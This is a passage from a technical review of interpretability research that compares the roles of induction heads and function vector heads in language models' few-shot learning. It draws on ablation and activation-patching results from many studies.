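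Head scores only partly explain the shift. As one might expect, the grown model's top induction heads had higher induction scores than the dense model's, and its top FV heads had lower FV scores. But the looped model still depended more on its induction heads, even though its induction scores were close to the dense model's and its FV scores were slightly higher.

The shift may also partly reflect the loss of weaker FV heads, which the exclusion rule does not spare. It appears in the larger ablations, and a 20% ablation removes 115 heads while sparing only about a dozen FV heads. FV heads in the grown and looped models recur at regular intervals through the layers, so these models may have more near-duplicates that rank just below the cutoff. An induction ablation could remove some of them, which would make the models appear to rely more on induction heads than they do. Comparing the FV scores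 of the heads removed from each model would help settle this.

### Effects by position in the text

Kapl and colleagues also measured how much each ablation raised the loss at every position in texts of 4,096 tokens. They removed 51 heads, or 9% of the total.

After the first few tokens, ablating FV heads initially hurt predictions more than ablating induction heads. The damage from ablating FV heads then levelled off, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing with position. Induction heads eventually became more important in the grown and looped models, but FV heads remained more important at later tokens in the dense model.

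A plausible reason is that a longer text offers more to copy, whereas a few dozen tokens may be almost enough to identify the kind of text or task.

The dense model's curves seem to contradict its result on the token-loss difference, which fell more when the team ablated induction heads. The two results fit together because

change in token-loss difference = rise in loss at token 50 − rise in loss at token 500.

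In an invented example, ablating FV heads raises the loss by 0.30 at token 50 and 0.32 at token 500, while ablating induction heads raises it by 0.05 and 0.15. The FV ablation raises the loss more at both positions, but it lowers the token-loss difference by only 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the induction ablation, because subtracting one loss from the other cancels any increase common to both positions.

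This changes how to interpret the reversal that Yin and Steinhardt found. A small effect on the token-loss difference means that the contribution of FV heads doesn't grow much between token 50 and token 500, not that these heads are unimportant for ordinary text. However, the position curves have no random control, so removing any 51 heads might cause some of the damage at early positions.

### Heads that descend from the same ancestor

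In the grown model, every head in the final 36 layers descends from one of the 64 heads in the original four layers. Kapl and colleagues traced the twelve heads with the highest final induction scores back through each duplication and found only four ancestors. Ten of the twelve descend from two of these ancestors, both in the third original layer.

Those two ancestors were already strong induction heads before the first duplication. The published schedule puts that duplication at about 6.5 billion tokens, a little later than the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their models. Early duplications disrupted the induction pattern, but it recovered quickly with further training. The other two ancestors started with low scores, and their descendants became induction heads later.

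The top twelve FV heads have more varied origins. They descend from eight ancestors, and two of these, both in the last original layer, account for six of the twelve heads.

The locations of strong induction heads reflect how the grown and looped models were built. In the grown model, these heads recur at the same position within a layer, in layers that are four, eight or more apart. In the looped model, they recur on both passes through the shared block. The dense model has no comparable pattern.

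Tracing the heads shows that growth multiplies induction heads that form early, but not that the model needs the copies. One of the two main ancestors still has a high induction score in the finished model, but three of its copies now score higher. Ablating one family of heads at a time could test whether the copies do different things, but Kapl and colleagues do not report doing this.

They suggest that copying or repeating these early computations makes a model less likely to stop using them as it memorises more. To test whether reuse favours learning from context, they trained small image models on handwritten characters. Each character had a fixed label and also appeared with that label among the examples in the sequence, so a model could either get the label from the examples or memorise it. The grown and looped models kept more of their ability to learn new labels from the examples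 than a dense model of the same depth (12 layers), and they memorised fewer fixed labels.

A four-layer dense model did about as well as the grown model in both respects. The advantage may therefore come from starting shallow rather than from the copying. The team did not ablate heads in these image models, so the link between this preference and induction heads is a conjecture.

### Smaller models and the limits of the repetition

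Kapl and colleagues repeated the experiments with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. FV heads remained important at these sizes, but grown and looped models depended on them more than the dense model at some combinations of design and size and less at others. The evidence that reuse increases reliance on induction heads, at least at 3B, is stronger than the evidence that it reduces reliance on FV heads.

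Comparing the three model sizes cannot isolate the effect of scale, because their training setups also differed. The 360M models were trained on 210 billion tokens and the 1.7B models on 419 billion, more than four times as many as the 3B models. The 3B models also used different data, a different tokenizer and a longer context.

The team trained each language model only once. Two models that differ only in their random starting weights might also differ in how much they rely on induction heads, and nobody has measured by how much. The finding that FV heads matter more for few-shot tasks is less vulnerable to this problem because it appeared in all three 3B models.

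Using the same protocol makes the two studies easy to compare, but it also repeats the uneven way of choosing heads, which favours FV heads on few-shot tasks. The new models are smaller than the largest in the 2025 comparison and have not been trained to follow instructions. Still, the results show that the balance between the two kinds of head depends on how a model gets its depth, even when the training data and the number of layers it runs are the same. So the results should be applied cautiously to the much larger commercial models, whose designs are often not public.

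### Partial repetitions

Other groups have tested only one of the two kinds of head. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) ablated FV heads in six models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two are transformers, two are state-space models (which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention), and two are hybrids. As a control, they ablated random heads from outside the top 20% by FV score, to avoid removing FV heads by accident.

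FV heads mattered on 17 datasets that mostly test knowledge learned in training, such as capitals and translations, but much less on 16 datasets where the model has to classify a passage, for example by whether it contains hate speech. The team scored heads separately for the two groups, so the weaker effect does not come from choosing heads on the wrong kind of task.

The second group includes RTE, where Crosbie and Shutova found that ablating induction heads hurt performance more than ablating random heads. Induction heads might therefore matter more on the tasks where FV heads matter less. But the two studies used different models, and Wang, Tse and Zhu did not test induction heads.

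Results from Mamba2, one of their state-space models, also show the limits of ablation. Removing its supposed FV heads hurt performance about as much as in the other models, but adding those heads' average outputs to prompts without examples barely helped. The researchers conclude that these heads do something other than represent the task.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested only induction heads, in models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters that they trained themselves. Removing the top 2% in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads. They did not exclude FV heads from the removal, so the confound that Yin and Steinhardt identified could explain some of the drop in performance.

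Sabry and Belz also mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text of some models. This made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve few-shot performance. The models trained only on natural text had the largest relative losses from the ablation, so more active induction heads did not mean greater dependence on them.

Yang and colleagues tested models with up to 34 billion parameters, nearly five times the size of the largest model in the 2025 comparison. They did not rank heads by FV score or exclude FV heads from their ablations, so their results cannot be used to separate the effects of the two kinds of head at that size. Two other studies support the importance of FV heads on particular tasks. Şahin and colleagues found that FV heads matter for abstractive tasks in models they trained themselves. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports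 that performance on translating lists of words drops sharply when FV heads are removed.

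## Which tasks need induction heads: copying tokens, meanings and functions

Some tasks, such as copying a string of nonsense, may depend heavily on induction heads even if average performance across Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks does not. Translating a word seems to depend more on FV heads, but the model also has to carry the right word over from earlier in the prompt. Ordinary induction heads are poorly suited to this because they copy one token at a time, and "pommes de terre" and "potatoes" consist of different numbers of tokens.

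### Token heads and concept heads

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Sheridan Feucht, Eric Todd, Byron Wallace and David Bau argue that models have a separate kind of induction head for such cases, the concept induction head, which copies a whole word or name by its meaning. The familiar kind, the token induction head, copies the next token. They looked for both in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

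The search used activation patching. "Waxwing", the name of a bird, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The intact prompt has a run of random tokens ending in "bar", then "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again and "w". In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so "waxwing" no longer appears. The team took one head's output at the second "bar" of the intact prompt, inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt and measured

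concept copying score = average of [P(c₂ with the output inserted) − P(c₂)],

where c₂ is the second token of the word, here "ax". At "bar", the next token is "w", so a head that had picked up only the next token should not make "ax" more likely. If "ax" does become more likely, the head has probably picked up the whole word. The other score uses random tokens instead of a word and measures the very next one, r₁:

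token copying score = average of [P(r₁ with the output inserted) − P(r₁)].

A head could also get a high concept score by copying several tokens at once, regardless of their meaning. The team tested this with random tokens, and the largest effects were at most a third of those with real names.

Single heads have tiny effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B raises the probability of the second token by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly ten times the effect of the next head. Effects this small can be used to rank heads, but they are weak evidence that the model depends on those heads.

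Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane" (the tokens "window", "p" and "ane"), its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", because models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token. The standard induction score measures attention to the *next* token, and the top concept heads reached only about 0.20 on a version of that score. Small ablations that rank heads by induction score, including Yin and Steinhardt's, therefore probably miss many concept heads.

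### Removing one kind at a time

To find out what the heads contribute, the team gave the models vocabulary lists. One prompt lists ten numbered French words, then their English translations, and stops just before the tenth translation. If the tenth French word is "saumons", the model should continue with "salmon". Other lists ask for synonyms, antonyms or capitalised words. In two copying tasks, the second list repeats the first, using either English words or nonsense made of random tokens.

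The team mean-ablated the top heads in each ranking and ran 1,024 prompts per task. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Capitalising words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Large drop |

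Each ablation spares the tasks that the other one breaks, so general damage to the model cannot explain the pattern. English copying still works after either ablation, because either kind of head can do it.

The separation was less clean in other models. In Llama-3-8B, capitalisation seemed to use both kinds of head, and in OLMo-2-7B, ablating concept heads also made nonsense copying worse.

Pythia-6.9B is the main exception. Ablating its token heads also damaged its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms, although it still did fairly well at English copying and capitalisation. The team has no good explanation, but suggests that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in this model, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others were trained on at least 2 trillion. Seven of the twelve models in the 2025 comparison are Pythia models, so the distinction between the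 two kinds of head may not help much in interpreting those results.

Ablating concept heads in Llama-2-7B did less damage to translation when each French word was a single token. Token heads may be able to help with meaning when a token is a whole word.

The team ablated the top 32 token heads in each model, about 3% of the heads in Llama-2-7B, and asked the models to repeat text. Llama-2-7B paraphrased instead. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines", and the rest of the sentence kept most of its content in a different order. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form that did the same thing. The team compares this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

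There are only a handful of paraphrases, and the team chose 32 heads because that number was enough to disrupt exact copying without stopping all copying. Pythia-6.9B's version of the sentence lost most of the original meaning. When the prompt was a word list instead of a sentence, neither Pythia-6.9B nor OLMo-2-7B repeated any of the words.

### Meaning and task in translation

To translate "saumons", a model needs both the word's meaning and the target language. The team's patching experiments suggest that concept heads supply the meaning and FV heads the language.

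The team took the outputs of Llama-2-7B's concept heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them at the end of a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote "child" in Chinese. The effect was strongest when they moved the outputs of 80 heads, about 8% of the total. When they moved the outputs of FV heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

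The clearest evidence for the role of concept heads and for the role of FV heads comes from different sets of languages. Moving FV heads' outputs from the Spanish–Italian prompt to the Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. Patching concept heads worked least well between the French–English and German–Russian prompts, where patching FV heads worked best.

A follow-up paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), supports the claim that concept heads carry meaning. It used the weights of Llama-2-7B's concept heads to transform the model's hidden states, then tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest word to the result was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed states. The weights of token heads instead brought out the form of words, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

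One head can play both roles. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest FV score, by a wide margin. Across all heads, the correlation between the two scores is positive but weak.

This overlap complicates the 2025 comparison, which includes the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Removing that model's top FV heads probably also removes its strongest concept head, so some of the lost accuracy on translation may come from losing the word's meaning rather than the task. The vocabulary-list results have the opposite problem, because the concept-head ablations did not exclude FV heads. The patching experiments are better evidence that the two groups differ, since they change the meaning and the language separately.

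### Sequences without useful meaning

If concept heads are the only heads that can take over from token heads, ablating token heads should do the most damage on sequences whose tokens have no meaning to copy. Two studies of such sequences found that ablation had large effects.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences from chunks that repeat in random order. For example, if the chunks are "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", the token after "c" is "a" in the second chunk and "b" in the third, so the model has to use what came before "c" to predict the next token. In the main test, each sequence's chunks were four orderings of the same eight random tokens, and each chunk appeared eight times. A harder version also arranged the chunks into larger repeating units.

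Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence. When the researchers zero-ablated all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest stayed above chance but became much less accurate. Ablating the same number of random non-induction heads had small or negligible effects.

Some of these heads do more than copy. Over the course of a sequence, induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the token that had followed "c" in the right kind of chunk. They seem to rely on heads in earlier layers that pass on information about the preceding tokens. When the researchers removed one of these earlier heads from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed "c", but mostly lost the ability to pick the right one.

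These prompts contain no input-output examples, so the collapse is unlikely to come from lost task information. The study therefore provides clearer evidence for induction heads than most few-shot ablations, although it is less informative about few-shot tasks. The researchers repeated parts of it in four other small models and found similar heads, but they did not ablate the induction heads in those models.

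Recalling items in order is closer to a few-shot task. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 14 different letters. Each prompt showed lists followed by exact copies, and the model had to copy the last list. The table gives the probability that, after recalling a letter, the model next recalled the letter that followed it in the list. The random heads came from outside the top 300 by induction score.

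| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads ablated | 50 random heads ablated | 100 induction heads ablated | 100 random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

With 50 heads ablated, the difference between ablating induction heads and random heads is large in three of the four models. With 100, ablating random heads is also very damaging, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it does more damage than ablating induction heads. The base Llama model's results are noisy even with 25 heads ablated, where it scored 0.54 without the induction heads and 0.46 without the random ones.

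The choice of random heads may exaggerate the difference. Induction and FV scores are related, so excluding the top 300 heads from the control probably excludes most FV heads too, while ablating 50 induction heads could remove some. Removing them could impair copying, because a model might need FV heads to recognise from the examples that it should copy the list.

A simpler test avoids this problem because it has no task to recognise. Bajaj and colleagues gave the models 500 common words in random order and then repeated one of them. In the base Qwen2.5-7B, ablating 100 induction heads reduced the probability of the word that had followed it in the list from 0.17% to 0.03%, while ablating 100 random heads raised it to 0.27%. But in the base Gemma-2-9B, which had the strongest tendency to continue the list, the probability fell from 7.1% to 0.2% with induction heads ablated and also fell to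 0.5% with random heads ablated.

A very large drop can also mean that the model has stopped working properly. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports that, on letter-pattern tasks like those of Crosbie and Shutova, removing three or more induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut recall on patterned inputs by about 75 percentage points, but some of the outputs were broken.

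Removing only the heads with high induction scores can understate how much a model relies on copying circuits. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling the five known induction heads in GPT-2 small removed 60.8% of the model's gain from copying. Disabling a connected group of 30 heads removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups matched by layer. Most of the other heads in the group had almost no effect when disabled alone.

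There is also evidence that the need to copy is a main reason models develop induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a separate component for copying. These models repeated random sequences better than ordinary models, but only 4 of their heads had induction scores above 0.3 on 128-token sequences, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models.

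### Heads that pass on a function

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies a task that copying alone cannot solve. In a prompt such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", every example answer is one too high, so the model should answer 7 instead of 6, but the prompt contains no 7 to copy. Six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters learned to do this from examples, and Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples.

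The researchers traced the computation in Gemma-2-9B with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows a component's effect along a chosen route. They propose that the computation works as follows.

1. At the "=" in "1+1=3", early layers prepare the normal answer, 2. At the 3 that follows, a previous-token head attends back to the "=" and records the mismatch.
2. At the last "=" of the prompt, *function induction heads* attend to the answers in the examples, read these records and write a vector that means "add one".
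3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the normal answer to the query, 6, and raise the probability of 7.

In step 2, the current token is "=", and the heads attend to the tokens that followed earlier "=" signs, as ordinary induction heads do. An ordinary induction head would then make 3 and 5 more likely, but these heads pass on the relation between the expected answers and the ones given.

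With 16 examples, Gemma-2-9B answered 86% of the queries correctly. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs on normal addition prompts, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Zero-ablating or mean-ablating these heads also reduced accuracy to 0%. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

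To check that the heads carry "+1" and not particular answers, the researchers added their outputs, along with those of three weaker heads, to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the obvious answer is 3. This made 4 more likely. Each head contributes only part of the function. For an input *x*, one head makes *x* + 1 more likely, another makes all digits above *x* more likely, and another makes *x* itself less likely.

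Ablating the same six heads also reduced accuracy on other tasks with a shifted answer: adding two to a sum, choosing the letter after the correct option in a multiple-choice question, shifting letters in a cipher and adding in base 8. The evidence is limited to shifts like these, and the traced circuit accounts for about 78% of the effect in the original task. Gemma-2-9B was also more accurate when the right answer appeared among the examples, so ordinary copying may help in those cases.

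Function induction heads attend like induction heads, but their output works like a function vector, because it makes the model perform an operation when added to a new prompt. Ablating the heads with high induction scores might remove function induction heads or miss them, depending on how they behave on repeated random tokens.

An FV ranking could also miss function induction heads. In Llama-2-7B, Ye and colleagues found no overlap between their function induction heads, in layers 29 to 31, and Todd and colleagues' ten strongest FV heads, in layers 9 to 16. But Todd and colleagues scored heads on single-step tasks such as antonyms and capitals, where a late head that modifies an answer the model has already computed would contribute little. The lack of overlap may therefore partly reflect the choice of tasks.

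*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes another intermediate case in Llama-3-70B. Its prompts use random tokens arranged in the pattern ABA or ABB. Heads in the early layers mark each token's role in the pattern, "symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads in later layers find the token with that role. The symbolic heads perform induction over roles instead of tokens and are distinct from the model's standard induction heads.

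Symbolic induction heads also resemble FV heads. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, built a function vector for each pattern in Gemma 2-2B and added it to prompts without examples. This raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. Ablating the symbolic induction heads lowered it to 65%, while ablating the retrieval heads lowered it to 13%. On ABB, the vector raised accuracy from 11% to 89%, and ablating the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can therefore largely replace the output of the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs the later retrieval heads to turn a role into a token. Wessel multiplied the vectors by 25 before adding them, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the signal normally is.

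### What makes a task depend on each kind

Token induction heads matter most when the model has to reproduce exact tokens and can't use their meaning, as with nonsense words, shuffled lists and artificial sequences. If the text is meaningful, concept heads can also copy it, and ablating token heads impairs copying less.

FV heads matter more when the examples define an operation and the answer is not in the prompt. Translation is the clearest case. The prompt contains "saumons" but not "salmon", and the model has to infer from the examples that it should answer in English. It also needs the meaning of the French word, which concept heads supply. Calling such a task "FV-driven" is reasonable if it means that FV heads identify the task, but it leaves out the role of concept heads.

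Classification falls in between, because the labels are in the prompt but the model still has to choose the right one. Crosbie and Shutova's results with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels suggest that induction heads usually matter more when the labels have no ordinary meaning.

Yang and colleagues also found that classification and open-ended generation rely on different information. Vectors from heads that identify the available labels were crucial for steering a model on tasks with fixed labels. Vectors from heads that help the model choose the correct answer worked better for open-ended generation.

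Tasks that modify a familiar procedure, such as adding two numbers and then adding one, may need heads that combine an induction-like attention pattern with a function-like output. For these tasks, it is more useful to ask where a head attends and what it writes than whether the model uses induction heads or FV heads.

The choice of test tasks therefore affects which heads appear to drive few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks mostly use real words, and many require an answer that is not in the prompt. Both features favour FV heads. Token induction heads would probably play a much larger role in a test made up of serial numbers, passwords and unfamiliar variable names.

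## Whether function vector heads all work the same way

Ablating FV heads as a group measures only their combined effect, and some of them might do little or even work against the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, measured heads individually in three Pythia models. Among the heads that respond to the examples in a prompt, Wang found "writers," which support the correct label, and "cancellers," which suppress it.

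### Learning a rule from four examples

Each of Wang's prompts has four examples and a query. An example is two digits from 0 to 7 and a label, A or B, and the model has to supply the last label:

3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

The hidden rule here assigns A when the digits add up to more than 7, so the correct answer is A. In the "hierarchical" family of rules, the label depends on whether the first digit is above 3, the second digit is above 3, the sum is above 7 or the digits are equal. In the "modular" family, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang tested both families in models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, giving six settings.

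Four examples don't always determine the rule. In the prompt above, "A if the second digit is above 3" also fits all four examples and gives the answer B, so even a perfect reasoner would get some of these prompts wrong.

The main measure is

readout = log P(correct label) − log P(other label).

It is zero when the model gives the labels equal probability. A rise of 0.29 multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 1.3.

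### Giving each head a sign

Wang first converted each head's output directly into scores for the two labels, as the model does with its final state. Wang then subtracted the average score obtained with shuffled example labels to isolate the part that depends on the examples. Wang shortlisted the heads with a statistically significant remainder and those with the largest raw scores in either direction, which gave 20–30 candidates per setting.

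The next step used 200 pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Wang patched one head's output from the first prompt into the second, letting it affect the answer only directly and not through later layers. Then

head's effect = (readout after patching − readout of second prompt) / (readout of first prompt − readout of second prompt),

with all three readouts measured for the same label. Suppose the readout is 0.6 on the first prompt and −0.4 on the second. If patching one head raises −0.4 to −0.1, its effect is 0.3. If patching another lowers it to −0.5, its effect is −0.1.

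A head with a significant average effect counted as a writer if the effect was at least 0.05 and as a canceller if it was −0.05 or lower. The average covered only the 96 to 121 pairs per setting in which changing the rule moved the readout by more than 0.5 in the expected direction. Across the six settings, Wang identified 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified in both rule families.

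### Removing each group on new prompts

Wang then zero-ablated the groups on 500 new prompts per setting. The table shows how the average readout changed and how removing cancellers affected accuracy.

| Rules and model | Readout, writers removed | Readout, cancellers removed | Readout, both removed | Intact accuracy (%) | Accuracy, cancellers removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6 | 61.4 |
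| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6 | 60.0 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2 | 59.8 |

In all six settings, removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while removing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points.

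The first row shows how ablating heads as a group can mislead. Pythia-410M has eight writers and six cancellers for the hierarchical rules. Removing the writers lowers the readout by 0.25, removing the cancellers raises it by 0.29, and removing all 14 heads leaves it almost unchanged. Someone who ran only the last ablation and looked only at the average readout would conclude that the heads contribute nothing. In every setting, the combined effect is roughly the sum of the two separate effects, so it doesn't show how large either one is.

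This near-perfect cancellation is the extreme case, and in the other five settings the writers outweigh the cancellers. The cancellation also depends on the ablation method, because mean-ablating the same 14 heads lowered the readout by 0.17.

### Modest accuracy

If Wang drew rules and digits evenly, a model that always gave the label for "condition not met" would score about 61% on the hierarchical rules and 71% on the modular ones. No intact model beat those scores, so an ablation could raise accuracy just by making the model give the more common label more often.

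Some results look like this. Replacing the writers' outputs with their averages raised accuracy on the modular rules by 4.0 to 8.8 points, although these heads are supposed to support the right answer. The readout is better evidence for the two groups. Mean-ablating the cancellers raised it in all six settings, by 0.09 to 0.29, even though mean ablation keeps any constant push towards one label.

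### Why a head might suppress the right answer

Cancellers do more than add a fixed bias. One in layer 11 of Pythia-410M gets almost all of its negative contribution from the labels in the examples. When Wang kept its attention weights but shuffled the content they applied to, 82% of that contribution disappeared on the hierarchical rules and 52% on the modular ones.

A head's role can also change with the task. Wang removed the heads that act as cancellers for hierarchical rules in Pythia-410M, then tested the model on antonyms. The logit of the correct antonym fell by 1.56, so as a group these heads were helping on that task.

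Suppression may also be useful. In a study of invented labels, Gao and Gao found about two dozen "brake" heads that suppress whichever label appeared last. Removing them nearly tripled the correct label's lead but left the model biased towards the most recent label. Wang's cancellers may correct a similar bias, but accuracy rose without them, so any such benefit was smaller than the harm they did.

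### How far this applies to standard FV heads

Wang chose heads by their direct effect on the answer labels, whereas the standard FV score measures how much a head's average output restores the right answer, either directly or through later layers. FV heads seem to act largely through later layers, so Wang's method could miss some of them. The two methods could therefore select quite different heads, and Wang did not check how far the selections overlap.

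The standard score is also signed, so a head that lowers the probability of the right answer gets a negative score and does not reach the top 2%. Because the score is averaged over many tasks, a head could still qualify if it raises that probability on most tasks and lowers it on a few. But the top FV heads probably include fewer cancellers than Wang's selection.

The induction score has no such filter, since it measures only attention on random tokens. A group of heads chosen by induction score could more easily mix heads that make the right answer more likely with heads that make it less likely, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier reports of "false induction heads" that mislead the model. In the twelve-model comparison, removing induction heads from the larger models did about as much damage as removing random heads. That effect could be small because larger, opposing effects within the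 group cancel out. Wang's results do not show that this happens, but removing the heads as a group cannot rule it out.

Heads can also help in different ways. When Yang and colleagues removed the heads in Llama-3-8B that identify the available labels, the share of answers that used one of those labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the heads that choose between labels cut accuracy by about 30% but reduced that share by only about 10%. Wang's readout would not detect a head's contribution to identifying the labels, because a head that raises A and B equally doesn't change the difference between them.

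### How single examples add up to a function vector

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how heads chosen by the standard FV score combine the examples in one prompt. They tested six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The figures below are for Gemma-2-2B unless stated otherwise.

The team summed the FV heads' outputs at the last token to get a vector for the whole prompt. They then let the last token attend to only one example at a time, along with the query, which gave a separate vector for each example. The whole-prompt vector was close to a weighted sum of these:

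vector for the prompt ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is the vector from example *i* and the weights are the same for all prompts in a batch. On average, the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation in the real vectors. In a check with 20 examples per prompt on two tasks, which also included Gemma-2-9B, adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt without examples gave 82–112% of the accuracy that the real one did.

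This result was not guaranteed, even though a head's output is always a weighted sum of what it reads. The attention weights depend on the whole prompt, and hiding the other examples could have changed them in complicated ways. A more serious qualification is that when the team matched the example vectors to the wrong prompts as a control, the sum often still explained 70–80% of the variation. Much of the fit therefore reflects what all examples of a task have in common, rather than what is specific to each one.

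FV heads can attend more to some examples than to others. In a past-tense task, "let: let" might mean "copy the word", whereas "make: made" shows that the task is to change the tense. One experiment used prompts with ten examples, three of them informative in this way. Of the attention FV heads gave to examples, the informative ones received 32% when the examples could not attend to one another and 61% when they could. Earlier examples apparently help the model identify which ones reveal the task.

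To find out how this improves the vector, the team separated changes in where the heads attend from changes in the content they take from those positions. They tested 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt design across the six models. Changes in attention improved the vector's accuracy by at least five points in 146 combinations, and changes in content did so in 56.

An induction head matches the current token to earlier tokens, but on most of these ambiguous tasks, the FV heads' preference depended more on the examples than on the query. Capitalising words was the main exception. This difference supports treating the two kinds of head as distinct, even when both attend to the examples. However, the study combines the outputs of all the FV heads, so it doesn't show that each head selects examples in the same way.

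Wessel found a related pattern in Gemma 2-2B on the ABA and ABB tasks. Mostly the same heads were involved with one example as with ten, but the strongest symbolic induction head's contribution grew about eightfold. More examples seem to strengthen a signal in the same heads instead of involving new ones.

### Whether the vector survives a change of format

If FV heads carried only the idea of a relation, such as "opposite", their vector should be the same however the prompt asks for it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* tests this for seven relations, including antonyms and cause and effect, in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. One prompt format lists word pairs in English, another lists them in French or Spanish, and the third is multiple choice, with four options and a letter as the answer.

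Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation produced nearly orthogonal vectors. The multiple-choice vectors still formed a separate cluster when the answer was a word, so the need to answer with a letter does not explain the difference.

The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, regardless of format. They summed these heads' outputs into "concept vectors". The 20 best heads of this kind and the 20 best FV heads had zero to four heads in common, depending on the model.

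In one test, a prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favored the French translation and gave the antonym, "sweet", a probability of 2%. The table shows the tokens whose probabilities rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
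| French word pairs | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet". The function vectors carried the language or layout of their source prompts as well as the relation, whereas the concept vectors gave much the same result each time.

Concept vectors are more abstract than function vectors, but they do not drive the task. They had little effect on prompts without examples, and activation patching did not identify their heads, even across prompt formats. It did identify FV heads, though less clearly in some directions. Patching from French to English prompts identified four of the top five FV heads in Llama 3.1 70B, with a largest effect of 0.41. Patching from English to multiple-choice prompts identified two, with a largest effect of 0.02.

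Function vectors seem to transfer better between prompts that are worded differently than between prompts that require different kinds of answers. Nadaf, who built vectors from whole hidden states, moved them between prompts such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered accuracy by less than ten points for antonyms, plurals and past tenses.

### What "driving" few-shot learning can mean

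The finding that removing FV heads hurts few-shot accuracy holds even if some of those heads oppose others. If some of the removed heads were suppressing the right answer, the others must contribute more than the net loss in accuracy suggests. The size of that loss is therefore a poor measure of the group's total contribution, and it doesn't show what any single head contributes.

FV heads as a group also do only part of the computation. In Wessel's ABA task, adding a function vector helped little without the later retrieval heads. FV heads can drive few-shot learning in the sense that later layers depend on them for information about the task. Those layers still have to compute the answer, and a head that helps them do so on one task may interfere on another.

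## How the two kinds of head develop during training

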